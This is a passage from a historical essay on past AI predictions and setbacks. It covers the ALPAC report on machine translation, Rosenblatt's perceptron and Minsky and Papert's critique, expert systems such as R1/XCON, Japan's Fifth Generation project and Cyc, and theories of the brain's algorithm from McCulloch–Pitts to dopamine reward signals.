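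Bar-Hillel conceded that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific writing, perhaps absent from a whole article. But nobody could know in advance where they would occur, so a person would have to check everything. He wanted researchers to accept this and build systems in which machines and people shared the work. This was a good argument against promising unsupervised translation of human quality in 1960, but it was weaker as an argument that such translation would always be impossible, because it rested on the lack of any known method. Bar-Hillel (1962) nevertheless predicted that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

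### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the American agencies that paid for the research wanted advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories engineer who had asked whether he would live to see Minsky's predictions come true. Another member, Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned. Oettinger (1963) had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

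ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The committee printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system left the reader to choose between alternatives, as in "countries of the world/peace". Another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". In a separate test, readers of unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations.

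Human editing made machine translations more readable but removed the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for the edited versions, while outside translators charged $33. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

ALPAC also printed some sentences from the 1954 system and pointed out that they were more readable than the output of its successors. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this compared general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental, with a demonstration system built for a restricted set of sentences. He is right that this was a poor way to judge the newer systems, but the comparison does show how little anyone could have learned from the 1954 demonstration about the difficulty of translating ordinary text. The committee itself called those early results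 "deceptively encouraging".

Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but that it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the necessary knowledge. His forecast has proved more accurate than Dostert's or Bar-Hillel's. He had also written that research had hit a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately.

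According to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, the American government responded to the ALPAC report by cancelling all funding for translation projects. But according to Hutchins, the projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before the report, and Georgetown had received no money since 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. He also thinks the government had spent $12–13 million on translation research, not the $20 million that ALPAC gave for translation and related subjects. Still, he agrees that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and persuaded other scientists that the field had failed.

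ALPAC had not recommended abandoning research on language. Its chairman asked for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics. Some of this research was to be on a large scale because work with "miniature models of language" had proved deceptive.

### What the perceptron did

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that learned from examples, so that nobody would have to write rules for it. His perceptron was a simple artificial neuron. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold *θ*:

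output = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ ≥ *θ*, and 0 otherwise

The inputs might be 1 for each light sensor that detects a mark and 0 for each that does not. The perceptron learns by correcting its mistakes. If *t* is the correct answer and *y* is the output, then after each example:

new *w*ᵢ = old *w*ᵢ + (*t* − *y*)*x*ᵢ

new *θ* = old *θ* − (*t* − *y*)

A correct output changes nothing, because *t* − *y* is zero. The table shows a two-input perceptron learning to output 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The perceptron starts with both weights at 0 and the threshold at 1, and the table includes only the examples it gets wrong.

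| Inputs | Correct answer | Output | New *w*₁ | New *w*₂ | New *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After four corrections, the perceptron gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. Mathematicians soon proved that a perceptron corrected in this way always reaches the right answers eventually if suitable weights exist.

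Rosenblatt and the Navy, which funded him, showed a simulated perceptron to reporters in July 1958. It ran on an IBM 704 and learned in fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right (also described in Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022, *A Brief History of AI*). A weighted sum can do this easily, with positive weights for the sensors on one side and negative weights for those on the other.

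On 8 July the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Later perceptrons were expected to recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. Five days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

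Some of the reporters' excitement came from Rosenblatt himself. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that "we are now about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He gave no date, but "about to" suggests he expected it soon. The claim about training is odd, because someone had to supply the correct answers for the left-and-right cards.

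### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the rule "one or the other, but not both". With two inputs, the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that some choice of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *θ* makes a perceptron do this. Each pair of inputs then imposes a condition:

1. Inputs 0, 0 must give 0, so 0 < *θ*.
2. Inputs 1, 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ ≥ *θ*.
3. Inputs 0, 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ ≥ *θ*.
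4. Inputs 1, 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *θ*.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive, 2*θ* is larger than *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also larger than *θ*. This contradicts condition 4, so no such weights exist for training to find.

A network with a second layer can compute exclusive-or. In one such network, unit A outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1, and unit B outputs 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 2. A final unit outputs 1 when A − B ≥ 1, which happens when at least one input is active but not both.

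Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) analyzed machines in which fixed detectors each examine part of an image and a single perceptron weighs the results. It proved that such a machine needs at least one detector that examines every point to tell whether an image has an odd number of black points. Exclusive-or is the two-point version of this problem. The book also proved that if each detector can examine only a fixed number of points, the machine cannot tell whether a figure in a large enough image is all in one piece.

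These theorems do not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, extending the perceptron to many layers would be fruitless, and they invited others to confirm or refute this. Researchers already knew that layered networks could compute such functions, but training them was difficult because Rosenblatt's rule needs a correct answer for each unit it adjusts, and the examples supply one only for the final output. Rosenblatt's group was working on the problem well before the book appeared, and a report edited by Rosenblatt (1963) includes a mathematical paper on four-layer perceptrons.

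### Did the book end the funding?

In a passage that Muehlhauser cites, Russell and Norvig say that money for neural-network research "soon dwindled to almost nothing" as a result of the book. Toosi and colleagues say only that it contributed to the cuts. Their account is unreliable here, since they also claim that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports were aimed mostly at neural networks. ALPAC was examining translation, and Lighthill's main target was general-purpose robots.

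The timing suggests that the decline of perceptron research began before Minsky and Papert published their results. The Stanford Research Institute had contributed to Rosenblatt's 1963 report, but by 1966 it was building Shakey, a robot that relied heavily on search and logic. Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to the decline, because they had been circulating their results for some years before publication. The field also lost its best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

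The book probably hastened a decline that had already started because nobody could train networks with several layers. Showing that it did more would require comparing yearly grants before and after 1969 and finding out what the officials who refused funding had read.

### How multilayer networks got past both obstacles

The missing training method, backpropagation, became widely known in 1986, and some researchers also proposed it as a theory of how the brain learns. Backpropagation replaces the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. The program then uses calculus to work out how much each weight in each layer contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. With enough examples and fast enough computers, networks trained this way learned to recognise faces and speech, much as the *Times* had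 predicted for later perceptrons.

Multilayer networks also took over translation. Google began moving its translation service to them in 2016, and the following year its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and tested it mainly on translation. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts the list according to the other words in the passage and their order. It can therefore represent "pen" differently in Bar-Hillel's two inkstand sentences.

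Weaver's suggestion about surrounding words turned out to be more useful than Bar-Hillel allowed. Bar-Hillel had assumed that someone would have to write the encyclopedia and put it into the machine. Networks instead learned much of the relevant knowledge about toy boxes and playpens from training on enormous amounts of text. Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics".

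Dostert's delay ratio depends on what counts as an important functional area. A Canadian system was translating public weather forecasts by 1977, which gives a ratio of (1977 − 1954) ÷ 5 = 4.6. If the target is ordinary text on most subjects, 2016 is a reasonable date and the ratio is 12.4.

By the mid-2020s, language models could translate everyday text between major languages well enough for many people to use the results unedited. They were less reliable in languages with little written material to train on. The sentence about the pen is now a weak test, because it has been discussed so often that the models' training text almost certainly includes both it and the answer. Where a mistake would be serious, as in contracts or medical instructions, clients still commonly pay a person to check the machine's work, as Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960.

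## Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project, 1980–1993

By the time McCarthy was estimating that human-level AI would take five to 500 years, some of his colleagues had found a more modest product to sell, the expert system. This is a program that applies if-then rules to one narrow job, such as diagnosing blood infections. Its builders question human specialists to get the rules, then write them in by hand. In the early 1980s, expert systems brought in more money than AI had attracted before, and the Japanese government announced a ten-year plan to build computers that would do much more.

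### How a chain of rules works

An expert system keeps its rules separate from its working memory, which lists the facts of the current case. A third component, the interpreter, looks for a rule whose conditions match those facts and applies it. This changes the working memory, which may allow another rule to apply. Here are three simplified rules for checking a computer order:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller, add a controller.
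2. If a controller has no slot and the cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller is in a slot and the drive has no cable, add a cable and connect the two.

Suppose a customer orders a drive and a cabinet with one free slot. At first only rule 1 matches, so the program adds a controller. Then rule 2 matches, and the program puts the controller in the slot. Rule 3 now matches, and the program adds a cable. No other rule matches, so the program stops. It has added two parts that the customer forgot. Nobody had to foresee this particular order, and in principle an engineer could extend the program just by adding rules.

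### R1 at Digital

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers choose among about 400 components for its VAX-11/780, so most orders were unique. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where each component went. Digital had repeatedly tried and failed to automate this work with conventional programs.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to try an expert system. According to his *The Formative Years* (1981), the first version of R1, later called XCON, took three months to build and had about 250 rules, including one with eight conditions for installing a terminal interface. McDermott guessed that R1 had half the knowledge it needed and could be adequate in four or five months. This guess "somehow became a commitment" to configure at least 75% of orders correctly by the end of September 1979, and he met the deadline with a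 day and a half to spare. But he had underestimated the knowledge required. R1 ended up with about 750 rules, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

Six specialists then checked R1's output for 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in finer details that the human configurers did not work out. Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980.

R1 succeeded partly because it hardly had to search. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, so an exhaustive search would have covered 3^1000 combinations, a number with 478 digits. But R1 always had enough knowledge on this task to pick the right next step, so it never had to undo one. McDermott knew this was lucky, because he and Digital had nearly started with the older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules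 for combining them. He thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

R1 was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and the university teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* both put the figure at $25 million. The teaching page adds that R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. Even the lower figure far exceeds the cost of the first working version, which took less than one person-year to build.

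Other companies hoped for similar savings. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. By then DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which saved it about $10 million a year. That averaged about $100,000 per system, so R1 was a poor guide to what a typical expert system would save.

### Japan's ten-year plan

From 1979 a committee at the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body with government and industry support, planned a "fifth generation" of computers for the 1990s. The first four had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense integrated circuits. In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the committee hoped for a "quantum leap" in computing in about ten years. People would talk to the new machines in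 everyday language and show them pictures. The machines would write programs from ordinary descriptions and would have powers of learning, association and inference "just like ours". In a summary published the next spring, JIPDEC (1982) wrote that their intelligence would improve to "approach that of a human being".

Some of the detailed targets were easier to check. The planners wanted a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, with people handling the rest. They also wanted machines that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing computers could.

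An inference here means one application of a logical rule, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z". To find someone's grandchildren, a computer looks up the children of each of that person's children. A parallel machine can do all these lookups at once, each on a different processor. The planners expected that a machine that did this on a large scale, with enough stored knowledge, would support all the other abilities on their list.

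The Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in 1982 to carry out the project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built a series of parallel inference machines, including one with 512 processors, that reached the lower end of the speed target. One of their programs, a theorem prover, settled some open questions in algebra.

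By the mid-1980s, ICOT was concentrating on hardware for logic programs and databases, and was doing little direct research on AI or on how people would talk to the machines. Its statement *Aim of the Project* describes the purpose as combining knowledge processing with parallel processing and building a prototype to evaluate the result. The prototype could meet this aim without conversation or vision, which had been central to the 1981 plan.

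Verdicts on the project differ because the engineers built the machine they had specified, but its fast inference did not bring the other abilities the planners had assumed would follow. Extra speed could do little against the combinatorial explosion. ICOT said in 1993 that it had achieved its initial goal. The IPSJ Computer Museum in Japan calls the result the world's fastest and largest computer for knowledge processing, although very few others were building one. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls it a "disastrous failure" that customers ignored even when the ministry gave the software away.

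### The American response

The Japanese plan alarmed other governments. Britain restored much of the money it had cut after the Lighthill report, and American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme that cost about a billion dollars. It had three military goals:

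- For the Army, an autonomous vehicle that could scout across country.
- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" that would monitor an aircraft and advise its pilot in combat.
- For the Navy, a battle-management system that would help commanders assess threats and plan operations.

The vehicle fell furthest short of its target. By 1987 it could follow a test road near Denver at about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows and changing light could make it lose the edge of the road, and DARPA soon stopped funding it. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 212-kilometre desert race that DARPA had organised. If that counts as reaching the goal, and the deadline was the end of the ten-year programme, the delay ratio is (2005 − 1983) ÷ 10 = 2.2. This ratio understates the delay, because a military scout would also have had to choose its own route and avoid an enemy.

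The pilot's associate worked in simulators, but no air force put it into regular service. The Navy had more success with a narrower expert system, which its Pacific Fleet headquarters used to work out the effects of a ship becoming unavailable and to suggest replacements.

### Why more rules stopped helping

Collecting the rules was slow. Digital's specialists could describe the main stages of configuring a computer, but they recalled many of the details only when McDermott showed them R1's mistakes. He wrote several rules after each conversation. This was practical for one profitable task, but every new subject required more specialists and more conversations.

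The finished programs were also brittle, meaning they failed badly on cases just outside those their builders had considered. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that programs which reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for practical work. Most useful systems therefore relied on specialists' ready-made tactics, which save time but leave out the reasons behind them. One example is Mycin, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for infections. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if a doctor entered a diagnosis of cholera, Mycin would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would already have died of dehydration. Any doctor would know to replace the lost fluid, so nobody had thought to write a rule for it.

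Rules also interfered with one another. When several matched at once, R1's interpreter chose the one that took account of more facts, on the assumption that it was written for that special case. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth rule to the three above: if a controller has no slot, the cabinet has a free slot and the order includes a network card, put the card in that slot. For an order with a network card, this rule takes precedence over rule 2 and fills the only slot. Rule 3 then never applies, and the customer receives a drive that isn't connected to anything, even though each rule looks sensible.

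By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and Digital was changing about half of them every year. The number of possible pairs of rules had grown from about 31,000 in the first version to about 19 million. Most of those pairs could never interact, because each group of rules covered a separate part of the task, but engineers still had to find the ones that did. Digital eventually designed a new programming language to make the rules easier to maintain.

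### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who moved from Stanford to MCC in 1984, thought that a vastly larger set of rules would fix brittleness. He often said that a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in a rusty car. His project, Cyc, was meant to record the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it, such as the fact that people stay dead once they die. This was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had ruled out.

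In the mid-1980s, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. He expected that after ten years of entry by hand, around the end of 1994, it would have enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading. It never reached that point. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, was still adding knowledge by hand decades later and had entered tens of millions of rules and facts by the time Lenat died in 2023. Most were simple facts, so the total isn't directly comparable with his estimate.

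Cyc was of some use, since Cycorp sold software for particular tasks in health care and other industries, but the forecast that it would soon teach itself was wrong. Lenat's supporters could say that he never had enough staff or money to test the idea properly. This is hard to refute because he had not said in advance how much knowledge Cyc would need before its failure to improve as expected showed that the idea was wrong.

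### The 1984 warning

AI researchers discussed the possibility of a collapse before it happened. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel whose transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He described a worst case for 1989 in which the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan would abandon its project, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to hide their connection with AI. He said that this was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", so the term was already in use when the panel spread it. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* attributes the warning to Schank and Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel.

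Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried that large companies were hiring people with little training in AI, and that when the results were disappointing, the companies' presidents would complain to the Defense Department. He also admitted that one of his own predictions had failed. Ten years earlier he had told a colleague that he could solve certain hard problems in ten years, and now he thought that even fifty might not be enough.

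B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought the main error was to see a few working systems and assume that "all it takes is more of the same", run faster. That fairly describes the Japanese planners' approach, and Lenat was about to do something similar. John McDermott, who built R1, was less worried. He expected customers whose systems fell short to become better informed and carry on. But when an audience member asked for successful systems other than R1, he named several but could not say how much most of them were used or how much they saved.

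Drew McDermott had called even a milder version of the worst case unlikely. Ronald Ohlander, who represented DARPA, put the chance of another cut like the one to its speech research in the 1970s at "nil". Both predictions proved wrong within four years. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the main AI programming language, collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up with them. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI.

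The worst case did not fully happen. Japan's project lasted until 1993, and Digital had 40 expert systems in use in 1988, much as John McDermott's view would suggest. The renaming had begun before the winter. A man from a large company told the 1984 panel that his group was already dropping the term "AI" and calling its products "knowledge systems".

### What the boom had promised

Muehlhauser argues that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow programs, not human-level AI. A large collection of published predictions contains only three from 1971 to 1992 that give a date for human-level AI. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three were based on the growth of computer power, which had little to do with expert systems. *Fortune* ran an article in 1982 on whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but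 most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

The companies' own hopes support his view. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading promoter of expert systems, wrote *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988) with two colleagues about firms that used them. According to the Los Angeles Times review, the book describes changes in how corporations did their work, and its subtitle promises "huge profits". John McDermott told the panel that he often had to persuade customers that a system could do more than they expected. Some people did expect more, including a property developer Schank had met, who believed that an expert system already contained everything a specialist knew and behaved "just like a person".

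The Fifth Generation plan fits Muehlhauser's claim less well. JIPDEC never promised human-level AI outright, and "approach" is too vague to score. But a computer that could converse, understand pictures, learn and write its own programs would have been far more than a narrow business tool. A count of individual forecasters' dates for human-level AI would leave out this committee's list of abilities, though governments spent hundreds of millions of dollars in response to it.

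If the target was a computer that could converse in everyday language and write programs from ordinary descriptions, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT arguably met it in 2022, which gives a delay ratio of (2022 − 1981) ÷ 10 = 4.1. The Japanese planners were right that such a machine would need parallel processing on a huge scale, but ChatGPT's processors run a neural network rather than logical inference from hand-written rules.

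## Claims to have found the brain's algorithm, 1943–2025

Several researchers looking for the rules that neurons follow proposed that one simple principle underlies most of what the brain does. If they were right, that principle would explain perception, memory and thought together, and engineers could copy it. Most of these proposals gave no date, so a delay ratio is little help in judging them. It is more useful to ask what each one predicted that its rivals did not.

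### Neurons as logic

Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, made the first detailed proposal for the brain's algorithm in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They treated each neuron as a statement that is true when the neuron fires and false when it doesn't. They assumed that a neuron fires fully or not at all, that it needs a fixed number of active inputs to fire, and that a single active inhibitory input stops it from firing. They also assumed that each synapse takes one time step and that the wiring never changes. Such neurons can compute "and", "or" and "and not", and a large enough network can combine these operations in any order.

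Their worked example was an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, but one that stays there feels only cold. A circuit with two intermediate neurons, A and B, reproduces this:

- A fires one step after the cold receptor fires.
- B fires one step after A fires, provided the cold receptor was silent when A fired.
- The "hot" neuron fires one step after either B or the heat receptor fires.
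- The "cold" neuron fires one step after A and the cold receptor fire together.

The table shows which cells fire at each step.

| Step | Cold touch lasting one step | Cold touch lasting three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold receptor | Cold receptor |
| 2 | A | Cold receptor, A |
| 3 | B | Cold receptor, A, "cold" neuron |
| 4 | "Hot" neuron | A, "cold" neuron |
| 5 | None | B |
| 6 | None | "Hot" neuron |

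The brief touch produces only heat, as it should. The longer one produces cold, but also a flash of heat after it ends, which McCulloch and Pitts did not mention. Adding a few neurons would remove the flash. Being able to adjust the network this way is useful to an engineer but makes the theory hard to test, because some network will fit almost any behaviour. McCulloch and Pitts knew that many networks could produce the same behaviour, and warned that nobody could work out a person's wiring from behaviour alone.

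In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts wrote that for psychology, "specification of the net", meaning a description of how the brain's neurons are wired, "would contribute all that could be achieved in that field". They were more cautious about learning. They proved that a fixed network with loops could imitate one whose connections change, but added that they did not consider this a factual explanation of how people learn.

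The paper strongly influenced computing. Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often call it a landmark in the history of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Rosenblatt's perceptron was a McCulloch–Pitts neuron with adjustable weights.

### What the frog's eye reports

Sixteen years later, McCulloch and Pitts helped with an experiment that made their picture of the brain look much less promising. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes recordings from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve, made while the team used magnets to move small objects around the inside of an aluminium hemisphere in front of its eye. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, but this team also showed the frog things it might want to eat or run away from.

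They found four main kinds of fibre. One responded to sharp edges, one to small dark objects with curved outlines, one to moving edges and one to dimming. A fibre of the second kind stayed silent when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but did not respond when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The team was tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

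The eye was therefore doing a good deal of interpretation before any signal reached the brain. Lettvin and colleagues also concluded that a fibre measures the amount of the quality it responds to, which a single true-or-false statement can't express.

A network of logic neurons could also detect bugs, so the experiment did not refute the mathematics of 1943. Lettvin and colleagues said only that their results made it unlikely that the frog used some of the processes McCulloch and Pitts had proposed in 1947. But logic had not predicted their findings, and the frog's way of life explained them better. A frog will starve among dead flies because it responds only to food that moves. Many years later, Lettvin recalled that the result had convinced Pitts that logic was less central to the brain than he had hoped.

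### One operation for the whole cortex

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, handles vision, hearing, touch, movement and, in people, language, yet it looks much the same everywhere, with about six layers of similar cells. This made a single algorithm more plausible there than in a frog's eye, which has a narrower function.

In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle of Johns Hopkins University recorded from neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down, neurons at every depth tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as light pressure on one patch of skin. When he pushed it in at a slant, the stimulus they responded to changed abruptly about every half millimetre. He concluded that the cortex consists of vertical groups of neurons, or columns. Other researchers found similar groups in other areas, and the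 column came to be seen as an ["elementary unit of organization"] of the whole cortex, a phrase of Mountcastle's quoted in *The life of the cortical column*.

In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex carries out the same basic operation, though he did not say what that operation was. Under this proposal, the visual cortex handles sight and the auditory cortex handles hearing only because they receive different inputs.

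Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT produced the best-known evidence for this. Surgeons operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus, the brain's relay station, that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. In 2000 the laboratory reported that ferrets rewired on one side of the brain responded to a light as a visual signal rather than a sound, even when only the rewired pathway could have detected it.

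This is good evidence that inputs shape the cortex as it develops, but weaker evidence that the cortex performs a single operation. The auditory cortex was an imperfect substitute, because its map of angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex and the ferrets' eyesight was poorer on that side. Two areas could also develop in the same way and still do different calculations in the adult.

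In 2005, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research on the cortical column and reached "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". One of their arguments was that some squirrel monkeys have clear stripes in the visual cortex where neurons favour one eye or the other, while others have hardly any and seem to see just as well.

Anatomists also struggled to find where one column stops and the next begins. As *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* explains, Mountcastle knew that stained tissue showed no boundaries, and he suggested that the true unit was a much narrower "minicolumn" whose neurons connected mainly with one another. Later measurements in the cat's visual cortex counted against this, since 90% of the synapses were with neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn.

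Defenders of the column have a reasonable case in monkeys and people, where, according to *Columnar connectome*, tens of thousands of neurons in a column share a preference and respond together. But the arrangement might be a by-product of how synapses form, as Purves and colleagues argued. In *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*, Bush and Mainen (2015) described a computer model of a square millimetre of cat cortex in which columns helped the network settle on the right pattern faster and more accurately when the input was noisy. This suggests a use for columns, but doesn't show that cats need them for it.

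Neurons could still carry out a common operation without forming neat columns, but this evidence rules out the most obvious place to look for one.

### Jeff Hawkins and the thousand brains

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, took Mountcastle's proposal as the starting point for *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. He argued that the common operation was prediction. In his theory, each area of the cortex stores sequences of patterns, uses them to predict its next input, and signals higher areas when the prediction fails.

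Hawkins, to his credit, added a list of testable predictions. The first was that every area of the cortex, including those that receive signals directly from the senses, should contain cells that become active before an expected event. Later experiments partly supported this. In 2016, for example, Fiser and colleagues found neurons in the visual cortex of mice that fired shortly before the animals reached a familiar image in a virtual tunnel. But prediction is also central to other theories of the cortex, so the result does not favour his theory over the others.

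In 2018 Hawkins's company, Numenta, announced a broader theory, which it presented as a framework for how the whole cortex works, including abstract thought. The theory was inspired by grid cells, neurons in an older part of the brain that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced places in a room. Hawkins and his colleagues proposed that every cortical column has similar cells, which track where on an object the column's input comes from.

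When a fingertip touches a smooth curved surface, the column for that fingertip represents the objects it could belong to, such as a cup, a ball or a bottle. If the finger then moves a few centimetres and feels a handle, the column combines the movement with the two sensations and rules out everything but the cup. If several fingers touch the cup at once, their columns compare possibilities and can identify it without any movement. Hawkins called this the Thousand Brains Theory because every column learns its own models of objects.

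Numenta's simulations showed that the scheme can recognise objects, and a later open-source project has built software on the same principles, but neither shows that the cortex works this way. In 2021 Long and Zhang reported grid cells in the touch area of the rat's cortex. Those cells tracked where the rat was in its enclosure, whereas the theory requires cells in every column that track where a whisker or fingertip is on an object. Experimenters have not shown that such cells exist or that every column has them, so the claim to have explained the cortex was premature at best.

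### How would the brain learn it?

A theory of the brain's algorithm also has to explain how synapses acquire the right strengths. Backpropagation became an obvious candidate after it made multilayer networks trainable in the 1980s. Francis Crick, who had moved into neuroscience after co-discovering the structure of DNA, objected in *Nature* in 1989 that real neurons were very unlikely to be using it.

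A small example shows the problem. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer feeds two output neurons through synapses of strength 0.9 and −0.2, and the outputs were too low by 1 and 2. Leaving aside a factor for the neuron's own sensitivity, backpropagation works out its share of the error as

0.9 × 1 + (−0.2) × 2 = 0.5

The result is positive, so the neuron should have been more active. But to do this sum, the neuron needs information about the strengths of the synapses at the far end of its fibre, and Crick pointed out that nothing known carries such information back along it quickly enough. A separate set of return connections could carry the errors instead, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections, and nobody knew what would keep them matched.

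In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the match is less important than it seems by sending the errors back through fixed random strengths. If those were 0.4 and 0.3 in the example, the neuron would receive 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0. This signal is the wrong size but has the right sign, so the neuron still changes in a useful direction. Random strengths will often give the wrong sign at first, but as training continues, the forward strengths tend to roughly align with the return ones, and the signals improve.

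This answered part of Crick's objection. The method worked well on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, but in 2018 Bartunov and colleagues found that it and similar methods did far worse than backpropagation on a large collection of photographs. In 2020, Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that feedback in the cortex might approximate backpropagation by slightly changing neurons' activity, with the size of each change used as the error. So the brain may do something like backpropagation, but this is a much weaker claim than the one Crick attacked.

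Dopamine is the best example of an algorithm that neuroscientists did find. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning that a signal meant fruit juice. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised the pattern from a method that computer scientists had developed for teaching machines by reward. In its simplest form, the method calculates

error = reward received + reward now expected − reward expected a moment ago

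Suppose the juice is worth 1. An unexpected drop gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire faster than usual. Once the monkey has learned the signal, the error at the signal is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the neurons fire faster then too. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and they fire at their usual rate. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and their firing drops below that rate. Schultz had recorded all four responses. Later experimenters triggered dopamine neurons artificially in rats and caused the learning that the theory predicted.

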